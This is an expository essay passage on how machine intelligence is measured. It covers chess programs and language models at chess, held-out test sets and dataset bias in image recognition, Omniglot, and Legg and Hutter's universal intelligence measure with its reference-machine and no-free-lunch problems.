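On one view, the critics were unfair because they had long treated chess as the height of intellect and demoted it as soon as a machine won. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave researchers some reason for this suspicion in 1965, when he mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. Researchers arranged a match between Dreyfus and a program called MacHack, which beat him soundly, and used the result to deflect criticism of their field. But Dreyfus had never claimed to be a strong player, and his wider criticisms of AI did not depend on whether he could beat a computer.

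On the other view, we learn something about the task from each success. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whom Ensmenger quotes, said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said that one can play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

In the case of chess, Hofstadter's view has better support. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, and critics didn't need a new standard to notice that. It is also reasonable to change one's mind about what a task requires after seeing a machine do it by other means, which was one of the two options Shannon offered in 1950.

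Critics can use the same reply too readily, however. If a machine's success at any task proves that the task never needed intelligence, then nothing a machine does could count as evidence of intelligence. And even if a narrow method can solve a task, a machine that solves it may not be using one. Critics can avoid both mistakes by saying in advance what else a machine with general ability should be able to do, and then testing the machine on those things.

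### General methods and general agents

The best defence of research on single games is that it eventually produced methods that worked on several. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, describes AI as advancing largely by tackling one task after another, first crudely and then with gradual refinements. If some of those refinements carry over to other tasks, work on one game can be useful even if the program that plays it can do nothing else.

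That happened with Go, which has too many possible moves for Deep Blue's approach. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, but its successor, AlphaZero, learned each game only from the rules and from playing against itself. It became stronger than the best existing programs in Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

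AlphaZero replaces the hand-tuned evaluation function with a neural network. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses the probabilities to decide which lines to follow and the estimates to judge the resulting positions. The search usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

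Shannon had imagined something similar, a higher-level program that would adjust the numbers in the evaluation function based on the results of games. He thought the methods available in 1950 made this impractical. AlphaZero's search is also selective, as he had wanted, and in chess it examined far fewer positions per second than the conventional programs it beat.

DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, can look ahead without being given the rules. It learns a model that predicts what matters for choosing a move, such as the likely reward. It mastered chess, shogi and Go, as well as a large collection of Atari video games.

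Research on Go thus produced methods that were useful for other problems, roughly as Shannon had hoped chess research would. Ensmenger had written that computer chess, unlike the fruit fly, never had a "second act" in which it became useful for new questions. It got one with AlphaZero, when researchers used chess to test whether a method developed for Go would work elsewhere.

But a general method isn't the same as a general agent, which is a single system that can do many tasks. Developers can apply a general method to many tasks, but they produce a new system each time. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of three games, and the chess network would fail at the other two. It can't play Go, for example, because it has learned nothing about Go and can't take a Go board as input.

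The agent could also be defined as the whole learning system, including the training. On that definition AlphaZero looks more general, since the same learner succeeds at each of the games. The definition is fair if the tester applies it consistently, but the score then has to account for how much training the learner needed. In chess, AlphaZero played tens of millions of practice games, more than a person could play in thousands of lifetimes. This is what Chollet means by buying skill with data. People also had to supply the rules, or in MuZero's case a simulator to practise in, and restart training for every new game.

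A system can also look like a general agent while relying on a narrow one. In October 2026, Princeton researchers released Queen, a small language model that plays chess and explains its moves in words. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that Queen has a grandmaster-level rating of 2697. Queen contains a network, rated 2987, from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. Without that network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The comparison is a little harsh, because a system trained to rely on a component will do badly without it, but Queen's chess skill still comes mainly from a part that can only play chess.

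### Language models at the board

General-purpose language models are nearly the reverse of Deep Blue. They can discuss law, write programs and solve mathematical problems, but for several years they were terrible at chess. In 2024 the developer Maxim Saplin had models play 30 games each against a program that picked its legal moves at random, and none of them won a game. Shannon, who played against random moves on paper, could usually checkmate in four or five moves.

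*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to more than 50 models. On each turn a model could view the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. Ordinary language models won only 0.7% of their games against the random player and lost 71.9% because they failed to follow the instructions, for example by repeatedly choosing illegal moves. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, won 45.4%. OpenAI's o3 won every game at its medium setting. At its low setting, however, it was rated only about 758 against a chess engine, slightly above the average for Chess.com users.

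Kolasani and colleagues conclude that these models could not carry their strong reasoning in other fields over to chess. That seems fair for the models they tested. The models' results also changed a great deal with the format of the conversation. We should expect a general agent to beat an opponent that isn't trying to win, though it need not play as well as a chess engine.

Models have improved quickly since then. In August 2025 o3 won a tournament of general-purpose models, beating xAI's Grok 4–0 in the final, as Chessdom reported. By February 2026, according to a post on DEV Community, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the same organisers' chess rankings, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. In April, Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rating of 1869 on another leaderboard. The difference between that figure and o3's 758 doesn't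 measure progress, because Elo ratings from different groups of players aren't comparable, according to the *LLM Chess* leaderboard.

Puzzles make a better comparison, since every model faces the same positions. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, consists of 100 positions, each with a single best move. Epoch AI generated them by computer so that models could not have seen them elsewhere. In December 2025 no leading model solved as many as 40% of them. By July 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64%. Epoch AI also gave 20 of the puzzles to each of five human players, most of them strong club players or better. Two scored 75%, and the other three scored between 40% and 50%. Their puzzles were slightly harder than average, but GPT-5.6 Sol would probably still have come third.

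This result is better evidence of broad ability than Deep Blue's victory was, because GPT-5.6 Sol was not built specifically to play chess. It is still weak evidence, because language models learn from text that includes many chess games, and a developer who wants a higher score can train a model on chess directly. Epoch AI says that chess has little broader significance, and uses the puzzles partly because they are cheap and plausibly test planning and spatial reasoning. People can also test such a model directly on other tasks, such as reading a contract or repairing a program, which they could not do with Deep Blue.

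## Character recognition and tests that resemble the training data

Deep Blue's engineers told it which features of a chess position mattered, whereas programs that read handwriting mostly learn from examples. A programmer supplies thousands of labelled images of digits, and the program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. A program that learns can still be as narrow as one built by hand, because what it learns depends on the examples. Researchers usually test it on more examples of the same kind.

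### Testing on held-back examples

In the standard procedure, the researcher splits a single collection of labelled examples into a training set and a test set. The program learns from the training set, and the researcher then counts its mistakes on the test set. Holding back the test set exposes memorisation, because a program that merely stored every training image with its label would make no mistakes on those images but might be useless on any others.

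Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) explain the reasoning behind this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* A researcher wants to know the program's error rate on everything the source of the examples could produce. Nobody can observe that rate, so the researcher uses the error rate on the test set as an estimate. Suppose a program misreads 100 of 10,000 test digits. Its error rate on the test set is 1%, and the usual margin of error is 2 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. The researcher can be fairly confident that the program will misread between 0.8% and 1.2% of further digits from that source.

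The calculation assumes that the test examples did not influence the program and that the new digits come from the same source. In practice, developers try many versions and keep the ones that do best on the test, so the winning score tends to overstate the program's accuracy. With language models, test questions may also appear in the training text. The margin of 0.2 points doesn't cover digits written by people who learned a different style at school, or digits photographed at an angle.

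### Handwritten digits

The best-known test of this kind is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits that Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges put together in 1994. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructs how they made it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already released a training set written by 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a test set written by 500 high-school students, whose digits were considerably harder to read. A program trained on the first set and tested on the second had to read digits from a different kind of writer.

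MNIST removed that difficulty because its makers wanted the training and test sets to resemble each other. They put digits from half of the students in the training set and digits from the other half in the test set, then filled both sets with digits written by the employees. They also scaled each digit to a standard size and centred it. Programs still had to read digits by students whose handwriting was not in the training set, but they had now been trained on digits by other students.

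The full test set had 60,000 digits. The makers released only 10,000, perhaps because computers were slow, and the other 50,000 went missing. Over the next 25 years, hundreds of publications reported results on the same 10,000 digits, and many researchers suspected that programs had become adapted to them. Yadav and Bottou recreated the missing digits from the original collection and used them as a new test. The table shows error rates for programs trained on the standard training set.

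| Program | Official 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the three most similar training images | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Simple neural network | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5, a 1990s network designed for images | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18, a modern image network | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11, another modern image network | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Three modern networks combined | 0.24% | 0.32% |

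Every program did a little worse on the recovered digits, but their ranking hardly changed. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swapped places, though the gap between them was too small to mean much. Yadav and Bottou conclude that reusing a test set does some harm, but far less than people had feared.

The best program in the table misread 24 of the 10,000 official digits. The test is saturated, meaning the best programs score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

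The recovered digits were new to the programs, but they came from the same government collection and went through almost the same processing. Because of a rounding error in 1994, the digits in MNIST are on average half a pixel off centre, a shift few people would notice. Yadav and Bottou also found that programs trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the official test.

A bigger change is to test a digit reader on letters as well. *Morpho-MNIST* (2018) lists several datasets related to MNIST, including one that adds capital and small letters from the same government collection. A program that can only answer 0 to 9 can't get any of those letters right, however well it reads digits.

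### Rebuilding a test from the same source

There were no spare ImageNet photographs to test on, so Recht and colleagues had to collect new ones. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. For ImageNet, they took pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr that had been uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and showed them to paid online workers with nearly the same instructions. The workers saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given thing, such as a particular breed of dog. At least ten workers judged each picture. The researchers ended up with 10,000 new pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

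On the rebuilt ImageNet test mentioned earlier, programs lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy but kept their order. The best program's first guess was right for 83% of the old pictures and 72% of the new ones. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, programs lost 3 to 15 points.

Chance couldn't explain the drop in accuracy, since the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is at most one point. Tuning to the old pictures doesn't seem to explain it either, because the newest programs had benefited from the most tuning but lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. On ImageNet, a program's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy, minus 20.2 points, so a lead of five points on the old test grew to about five and a half on the new one.

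Recht and colleagues therefore suspected that the new pictures were harder, and tested this by assembling two more sets from the same pool. For the first set, they had tried to match the old pictures in the share of workers who selected each one. For the second, they accepted only pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and accuracy fell by 3.2 points on average. For the third, they took the pictures selected most often, and accuracy rose by 2.1 points. The labels were correct in all three sets. Accuracy differed by about 14 points between the hardest and easiest sets, roughly the whole range between the weakest and strongest modern networks in the study.

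Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that much of the loss came from the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a picture is. In a pool with many poor pictures, one that seven out of ten workers select would probably be selected by a smaller share of a larger group. After the researchers measured again and corrected for this bias, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point loss remained unexplained.

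This makes the programs look less fragile than they did in 2019. It also shows that a figure like "83% accurate" means little without a description of the pictures. In a small check on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new pictures that were hardest for programs as on the old pictures, so what makes a picture hard for a program may not make it hard for a person.

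### What rankings are good for

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has made the most sustained case for such benchmarks, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). He addresses the common complaints that fixed test sets narrow research, invite gaming and give a skewed picture of what programs can do. According to the bookseller Agenda Bookshop, he concludes that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, rather than its evaluation of any one of them.

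Yadav and Bottou explain why a ranking can remain reliable when a test is reused, even as the scores behind it become less certain. Suppose two programs take the same test of 10,000 digits. Both misread the same 160 digits, the first misreads another 40 and the second another 10. Their error rates are 2.0% and 1.7%, each with a margin of nearly 0.3 points. The margins overlap, but the 160 shared mistakes don't affect the comparison. If the programs were equally good, the other 50 mistakes should divide about evenly between them, and a split of 40 to 10 would be very unlikely. The difference would still be significant at the usual 95% level even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons on the same test. By contrast, the margin on the first program's own error rate grows to half a point after only 50 experiments.

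There is also evidence that rankings carry over to other image collections. Recht and colleagues describe a study in which Simon Kornblith and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on other collections. The networks that did better on ImageNet usually did better on the other collections too.

That is a good reason to use ImageNet for choosing between methods. A hospital that wants to classify X-rays might reasonably start with a network that did well on ordinary photographs. But Kornblith trained the networks again for each collection, much as DeepMind trained a new AlphaZero for each game, so the results are evidence about general methods, not general agents.

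### Training on one collection and testing on another

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, gave reasons to doubt that a large collection of photographs is a fair sample of what people see, even though photographs vary far more than centred digits. They trained a program to guess which of twelve popular collections a photograph came from. The best version was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. Most of the researchers' lab colleagues could do it too. Even when the program saw only cars, cut out of their backgrounds, it picked the right one of five collections 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. One collection tended to show cars from the side, and another had a lot of racing cars.

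They then trained six programs of the same kind to find photographs that contained a car, each on a different collection, and tested every program on all six collections. Each training set had 500 photographs with cars and 2,000 without. A program scores 100 if it ranks every photograph with a car above every photograph without one, and about 5 if it ranks them at random.

| Training collection | Score on the same collection | Average score on the other five |
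|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |

The average score fell from 53.4 to 27.5. The program trained on Caltech-101 had the highest score in the first column but came fourth on other people's photographs. Its near-perfect score mostly reflected how easy and uniform its own collection was. The program trained on PASCAL lost very little, so the size of the drop depends a lot on how varied the training pictures are. In a similar experiment with people instead of cars, the programs trained on PASCAL and ImageNet scored higher on average on the other collections than on their own, because some of the others were so easy.

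Torralba and Efros suggest several causes. Collectors prefer certain scenes, photographers tend to frame a thing in the same way, and people disagree about labels. A less obvious cause is the choice of pictures without the object. A program learns what a car is partly from examples of things that are not cars, and any collection contains only a tiny selection of those. When the researchers mixed in pictures without cars from other collections, scores on three of the six collections fell by about 20%.

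These programs predate modern neural networks, and both methods and collections have improved greatly since 2011. The underlying problem remains, and is now called shortcut learning. Suppose nearly all the cows in a collection are standing on grass. A network can learn to answer "cow" when it detects a cow's shape or when it detects a green field, and the field may be easier to learn. If the test pictures come from the same collection, a network using either rule will score well. Only a picture of a cow on a beach, or of an empty field, would show which rule the network had learned.

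Researchers have found this in real networks. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes earlier work in which networks gave different answers for the same object in different surroundings, and notes that the problem is hard to fix when the training pictures share a bias such as similar backgrounds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many apparently separate failures of neural networks are symptoms of shortcut learning, and that animals and students take shortcuts too. Agents that play computer games can similarly learn the particular levels they practised on. In each case the learner uses something that predicts the right answer as long as the source of the data stays the same.

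### The letter "a"

Douglas Hofstadter had a far more demanding idea of what it takes to recognise a character. His paper *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics* (1982) responded to Meta-Font, Donald Knuth's system for describing typefaces by numerical settings, such as those for the stroke of a pen. Hofstadter argued that no set of such settings could capture what makes something an "A". *Why Meta-Font Struck a Nerve* (Zender, 2026) quotes him as saying that some possible letters will be left out however many settings a programmer adds.

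In *Letter Spirit*, Hofstadter and McGraw (1993) propose that people know a letter as a combination of roles, which are ideas of what each stroke should do. A small "a" combines a loop at the bottom with something like an umbrella handle hanging over it. Designers can stretch each role a long way before readers stop recognising the letter. Even when letters were restricted to short straight lines on a grid of 21 points, people came up with hundreds of versions of each one. Hofstadter and McGraw hoped that explaining how people handle such concepts would bring "important headway on the problem of intelligence".

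This leads easily to the claim that a program would need general intelligence to recognise any "a" in any style. Success on MNIST does not refute that claim. *Metamagical Themas, 40 Years Later* (2022) credits Hofstadter with foresight for treating letter recognition as critical to AI, since it was among the first things modern neural networks did well. But those networks learned from many labelled examples and were tested on similar ones, whereas Hofstadter was interested in whether a program could recognise an "a" in a style that a designer had just invented. A held-back test can't settle that, because it contains only styles that somebody has already collected.

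Nobody has shown that reading extremely strange letters requires general intelligence. Hofstadter and others once thought chess required it, and a program might learn to read such letters without being able to do much else. His criticism of the tests is more convincing than his argument about what a program would need to pass a better one.

### Omniglot

In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum released a test that partly met what Hofstadter wanted, though it was still limited to handwriting. Their collection, Omniglot, has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets and only 20 drawings of each, whereas MNIST has ten characters and thousands of examples of each. Omniglot also records the pen movements.

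In the Omniglot challenge's best-known task, one-shot classification, a program is given one drawing of each of 20 characters from an alphabet that wasn't in its training data. It must then identify which of the 20 a new drawing shows. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. The program can't have learned those characters in advance, so the test comes closer to measuring learning than MNIST does. The other four tasks are to break a character into its strokes, draw a new example of it, invent a new character that fits a given alphabet, and invent one with no alphabet as a guide. A person who understands how a character is put together can do all of these.

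Lake and colleagues reviewed the results in *The Omniglot challenge* (2019). Many other researchers had used the collection by then, and they had made notable progress on one-shot classification but much less on the other four tasks. Most published work had also made classification easier by taking the characters in each trial from different alphabets, as *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) explains. A Greek letter is easier to tell from a Korean one than from another Greek letter. Lake and colleagues concluded that programs were still far from learning concepts as people do, which would take a single model that could perform many tasks.

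The history resembles that of computer chess. Omniglot was a broad test, but its makers couldn't make anyone use all of it. Classification produces one number that researchers can compare and improve, while judging whether an invented character suits its alphabet takes more work.

The popular part is now saturated too. Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) created a harder replacement with printed characters in *OmniPrint*. They explained that recent methods were almost perfect on Omniglot and that its characters, drawn online, didn't look natural.

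General-purpose models that accept images have since taken over much of the work of reading text, and researchers now look for their weak points in other scripts and styles. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) found that text-reading models still read only a handful of scripts well. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested whether models could identify the appearance of printed text in addition to reading it. The models named the text's colour correctly 89% to 100% of the time, but the best result for font style was 33.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. Making the options more visibly different hardly helped most models, which suggests that they were guessing. The models also did better with some scripts than others, which the researchers attribute to how often each script appears in the training data.

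## Intelligence as average success over all computable environments

Somebody chose the tasks in each of these tests, and a developer who knows the tasks can build a system for those alone. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid selecting tasks. They defined intelligence as success averaged over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, and called this universal intelligence. They published a short version in 2005 and the full argument in 2007.

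### From ten definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists. Binet wrote of adapting oneself to circumstances, W. F. Dearborn of the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", and W. V. Bingham of solving new problems. All ten describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Words like "profit" and "success" imply that the individual has a goal, which the definitions leave unspecified. The emphasis on learning and new situations implies that the individual can't know in advance everything it will face. Legg and Hutter summarize intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

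Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't mention reasoning, planning or abstract thought, though a statement signed by 52 experts lists all three. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities. An agent that can't plan will fail wherever success requires planning, which lowers its results even if nobody tests planning separately. A machine can also get credit for abilities that people lack.

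The agreement among the ten definitions is weaker evidence than it looks, because Legg and Hutter picked them for their similarity. They also discuss some that differ, such as Herbert Woodrow's "the capacity to acquire capacity", which concerns learning rather than success.

### The formula, term by term

Legg and Hutter write π for an agent and μ for an environment, and treat both as rules that assign probabilities. Given the history so far, π gives the probability of each possible next action, and μ gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. In their Two Coins Game, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. Always guessing "one" is therefore the best strategy for fair coins, but it may not be for biased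 ones. An agent that keeps count of the heads and adjusts its guess can do well with both.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Totals are hard to compare when the interaction never ends. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 per step, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the first agent has earned about 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 steps, the first has earned about 900 and the second 936. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count.

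The usual solution is discounting, which shrinks a reward by a constant factor for every step of delay. If the factor is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 at ten steps away and about 0.004 at a hundred. But then the agent has little reason to look more than about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need a longer view. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. This keeps every total finite and V between 0 and 1. Each environment's schedule of rewards then determines how much speed matters there.

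The set E contains every environment that meets this limit and whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. These environments can involve chance. For example, a very short program can state that a fair coin has a one-half probability of landing heads, even though no program can predict the toss. Many of the excluded environments could not be described in a finite way, let alone run as a test. Legg and Hutter add that no known law of nature is incomputable in this sense.

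E is infinite, so its members can't all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter used Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, to choose unequal weights. IQ tests already rely on this principle. If a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the examiner expects 10. Yet the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58. If simple environments carry more weight, an agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average.

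The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because a program that prints it almost always has to contain the whole string. Program lengths depend on the computer, so the definition has to name one, called the reference machine. It must be universal, meaning it can run any program given a suitable translation.

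K(μ) is the complexity of environment μ in bits, and the environment's weight is 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>. Each extra bit halves the weight. This is also the chance of writing the program by tossing a coin for every bit. No valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding 1. The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is then:

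Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

In words, take the agent's expected reward in each environment, multiply it by that environment's weight, and add up the results.

An environment can be complex without being difficult, as when an intricate world gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, questions whether Occam's razor should be used to weight environments. He argues that the razor favours short answers, but the programs that define environments serve as questions, and a longer program is a harder question that arguably deserves more weight. He grants that the weights must shrink eventually, because infinitely many environments have to share a finite total. As a result, all but a tiny part of any agent's score comes from a finite number of environments.

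### A worked example

Suppose only three environments existed, with complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits. A chess specialist plays perfectly and can do nothing else. A generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 5 bits | 0.031 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 8 bits | 0.004 | 1 | 0.6 |
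| **Υ** | | | **0.004** | **0.096** |

The generalist's score is about 25 times the specialist's. The real rules of chess would take far more than 8 bits, so playing chess well would add even less to a real specialist's score. Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue and rank it below a very crude learner that records what reward followed each action and usually repeats the most rewarding one.

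Legg and Hutter then improve the crude learner step by step. In one environment, the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The crude learner misses this pattern, but a version that remembers two steps can find it. Another environment is a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives a much larger one. Only a version that looks two rewards ahead will deliberately climb. Legg and Hutter argue that each improvement generally raises Υ, which would rank the agents in the order most people would expect.

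### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that maximises Υ and called it AIXI. It begins by treating every computable environment as possible, with the weights as its initial probabilities. After each observation and reward, it raises the probability of the environments in which they were likely and rules out those in which they couldn't have happened. Then it works out how much reward each available action would lead to, averaged over the remaining environments and assuming it keeps choosing well afterwards. It takes the action with the highest average.

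In the three-environment example, AIXI would initially assign a probability of 78% to the guessing game, 20% to the maze and 2% to chess. An observation that ruled out the guessing game but was equally likely in the other two would raise the maze to 89% and chess to 11%.

Υ is in effect the reward an agent can expect in an environment drawn at random according to the weights. AIXI gets the highest score because it chooses every action to maximise that expectation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states generally that an agent is optimal in this sense exactly when it has maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence. This doesn't independently confirm that Υ measures intelligence, since Legg and Hutter derived the measure from Hutter's work on AIXI.

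The agent that does best on average can still do badly in a particular case. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each and asks "Yes or No?" He hands over the note after a "yes" and pockets it after a "no". By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying "yes" every time, but the man shoots anyone who says it then. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter want to credit the choice that was most likely to succeed given what the agent knew, and averaging over many environments does this.

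### Changing the reference machine

Now suppose that the reference machine has the rules of chess built in. Describing chess then takes only 2 bits, while the guessing game takes 9 and the maze 10. The weights become 0.25 for chess, 0.002 for the guessing game and 0.001 for the maze. The specialist now scores 0.25 and the generalist about 0.152, so their order has reversed although neither agent's behavior has changed.

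Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could affect the ranking. They relied on a theorem that limits how much complexity can change. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it has a translating program, so changing the machine adds at most the length of the translator to any complexity. In the example, no complexity changed by more than 6 bits. But the weights are powers of two, so 6 bits multiplies the weight of chess by 64 and divides that of the guessing game by 64. The constant that bounds the change in complexity can therefore be large enough to reverse the ranking.

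Hibbard showed how far someone could exploit this by building a machine that favors one environment of their choice. The machine runs that environment when given the one-bit program "1". Programs that start with between one and ten zeros followed by a 1 do nothing, and all other environments run normally, but only after eleven zeros. The machine is still universal, but the chosen environment has a weight of one half, and all the others together have less than a thousandth. Υ is therefore almost exactly half the agent's reward in the chosen environment. If that environment is chess, a chess program ranks near the top.

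The most damaging results come from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). It describes a universal machine that gives great weight to an environment that runs normally while the agent keeps to a certain habit, such as doing nothing, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. An AIXI built on this machine keeps to the habit unless it already expects almost no future reward. When Υ is defined with an ordinary machine, such an AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of universal machine.

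AIXI does not learn that the threat is empty, because an agent that never tries an action gets no evidence about what would follow. A system that only predicts would recover, because it keeps receiving data whatever it predicts, and a badly chosen machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes.

Legg and Hutter suggested using only simple reference machines, and expected the choice among these to matter little for highly capable agents. The example partly supports this, since a generalist that earned 0.99 in all three environments would beat the specialist on both machines. But their suggestion requires deciding which machines are simple, and the reference machine was supposed to define "simple". Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they can imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution. Requiring short translators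 to and from a standard machine still leaves the problem of choosing the standard. It might not exclude the rigged machines either, since one that holds AIXI to its habit until AIXI's expected reward drops below a thousandth needs only ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

Hibbard preferred to give up neutrality and favour environments that resemble the physical world. He proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numbers and arithmetic, and setting a minimum length so that a few very short programs couldn't dominate the score.

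The newest reply, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026), replaces absolute simplicity with accessibility. Specifying the text of *Hamlet* might take the whole text, a short command if you have internet access, or just the title if you know the play by heart. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore favour programs that are short given all the information available at a particular starting point. They prove that another predictor can do better than this method only to the extent that that predictor's code already contains information about the data. This is a good defence of the choice for prediction, but an agent could still be too frightened to explore, and the measure becomes openly relative to a starting point.

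So Υ can't provide a single absolute scale of intelligence. It can still compare agents relative to a stated reference machine, and other researchers can inspect and dispute the weights that machine gives to environments.

Leike and Hutter proved that when all computable environments count, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Such an agent would score higher on any reference machine, whatever weights it gave the environments. Any two agents that differ in reward somewhere must at some point choose different actions. One environment leads up to that point and then rewards the first agent's choice for ever and the second's never. Another environment does the opposite. Each agent therefore does better than the other in some environment, however foolish it is.

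### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems give a similar result about averages. Suppose a player guesses the colour, red or black, of each of four cards before turning it over. If all 16 possible sequences have equal weight, every method of guessing gets two cards right on average. Even after three reds, the fourth card is equally likely to be red or black, because only two sequences start with three reds, and one of them ends in black.

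David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known no-free-lunch theorem in 1997, for methods that search for the best solution to a problem. Hibbard proved one for agents. He considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state, and gave equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then has the same measured intelligence, equal to the average of the possible rewards. He excluded environments that return to an earlier state because they can give the same reward for the same action each time, so an agent can learn which actions to repeat.

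Some critics have concluded from the no-free-lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem assumes all environments are weighted equally, while their measure, Υ, weights them unequally. But this means Υ can rank agents only because someone chose the weights.

We can't use experience to make the choice. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule that turns any whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. Each day the creatures receive one number, and only those whose rule returns it unchanged survive. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor handles those correctly. If all possible rules were equally common in the original population, only one survivor in 19 will handle a new number correctly on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. For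 selection to produce creatures that generalise, some rules must have been more common from the start. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that this was true in nature, because molecules can form simple computing devices more readily than complicated ones.

The case for using simplicity as the starting bias is fairly strong. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a single universal bias lets an algorithm succeed in every interesting domain, meaning problems with some structure. The ideal version of such an algorithm is Solomonoff induction, which predicts by weighting programs in much the same way as Υ weights environments. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* points out that it does worse than chance for ever on some sequences of zeros and ones. But Leike and Hutter cite a proof that it makes only a finite number of mistakes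 on any fixed sequence that a program can generate, so no program could produce those sequences. As AISafety.info's *What are the no free lunch theorems* stresses, the theorems hold only across the entire set of theoretically possible sequences.

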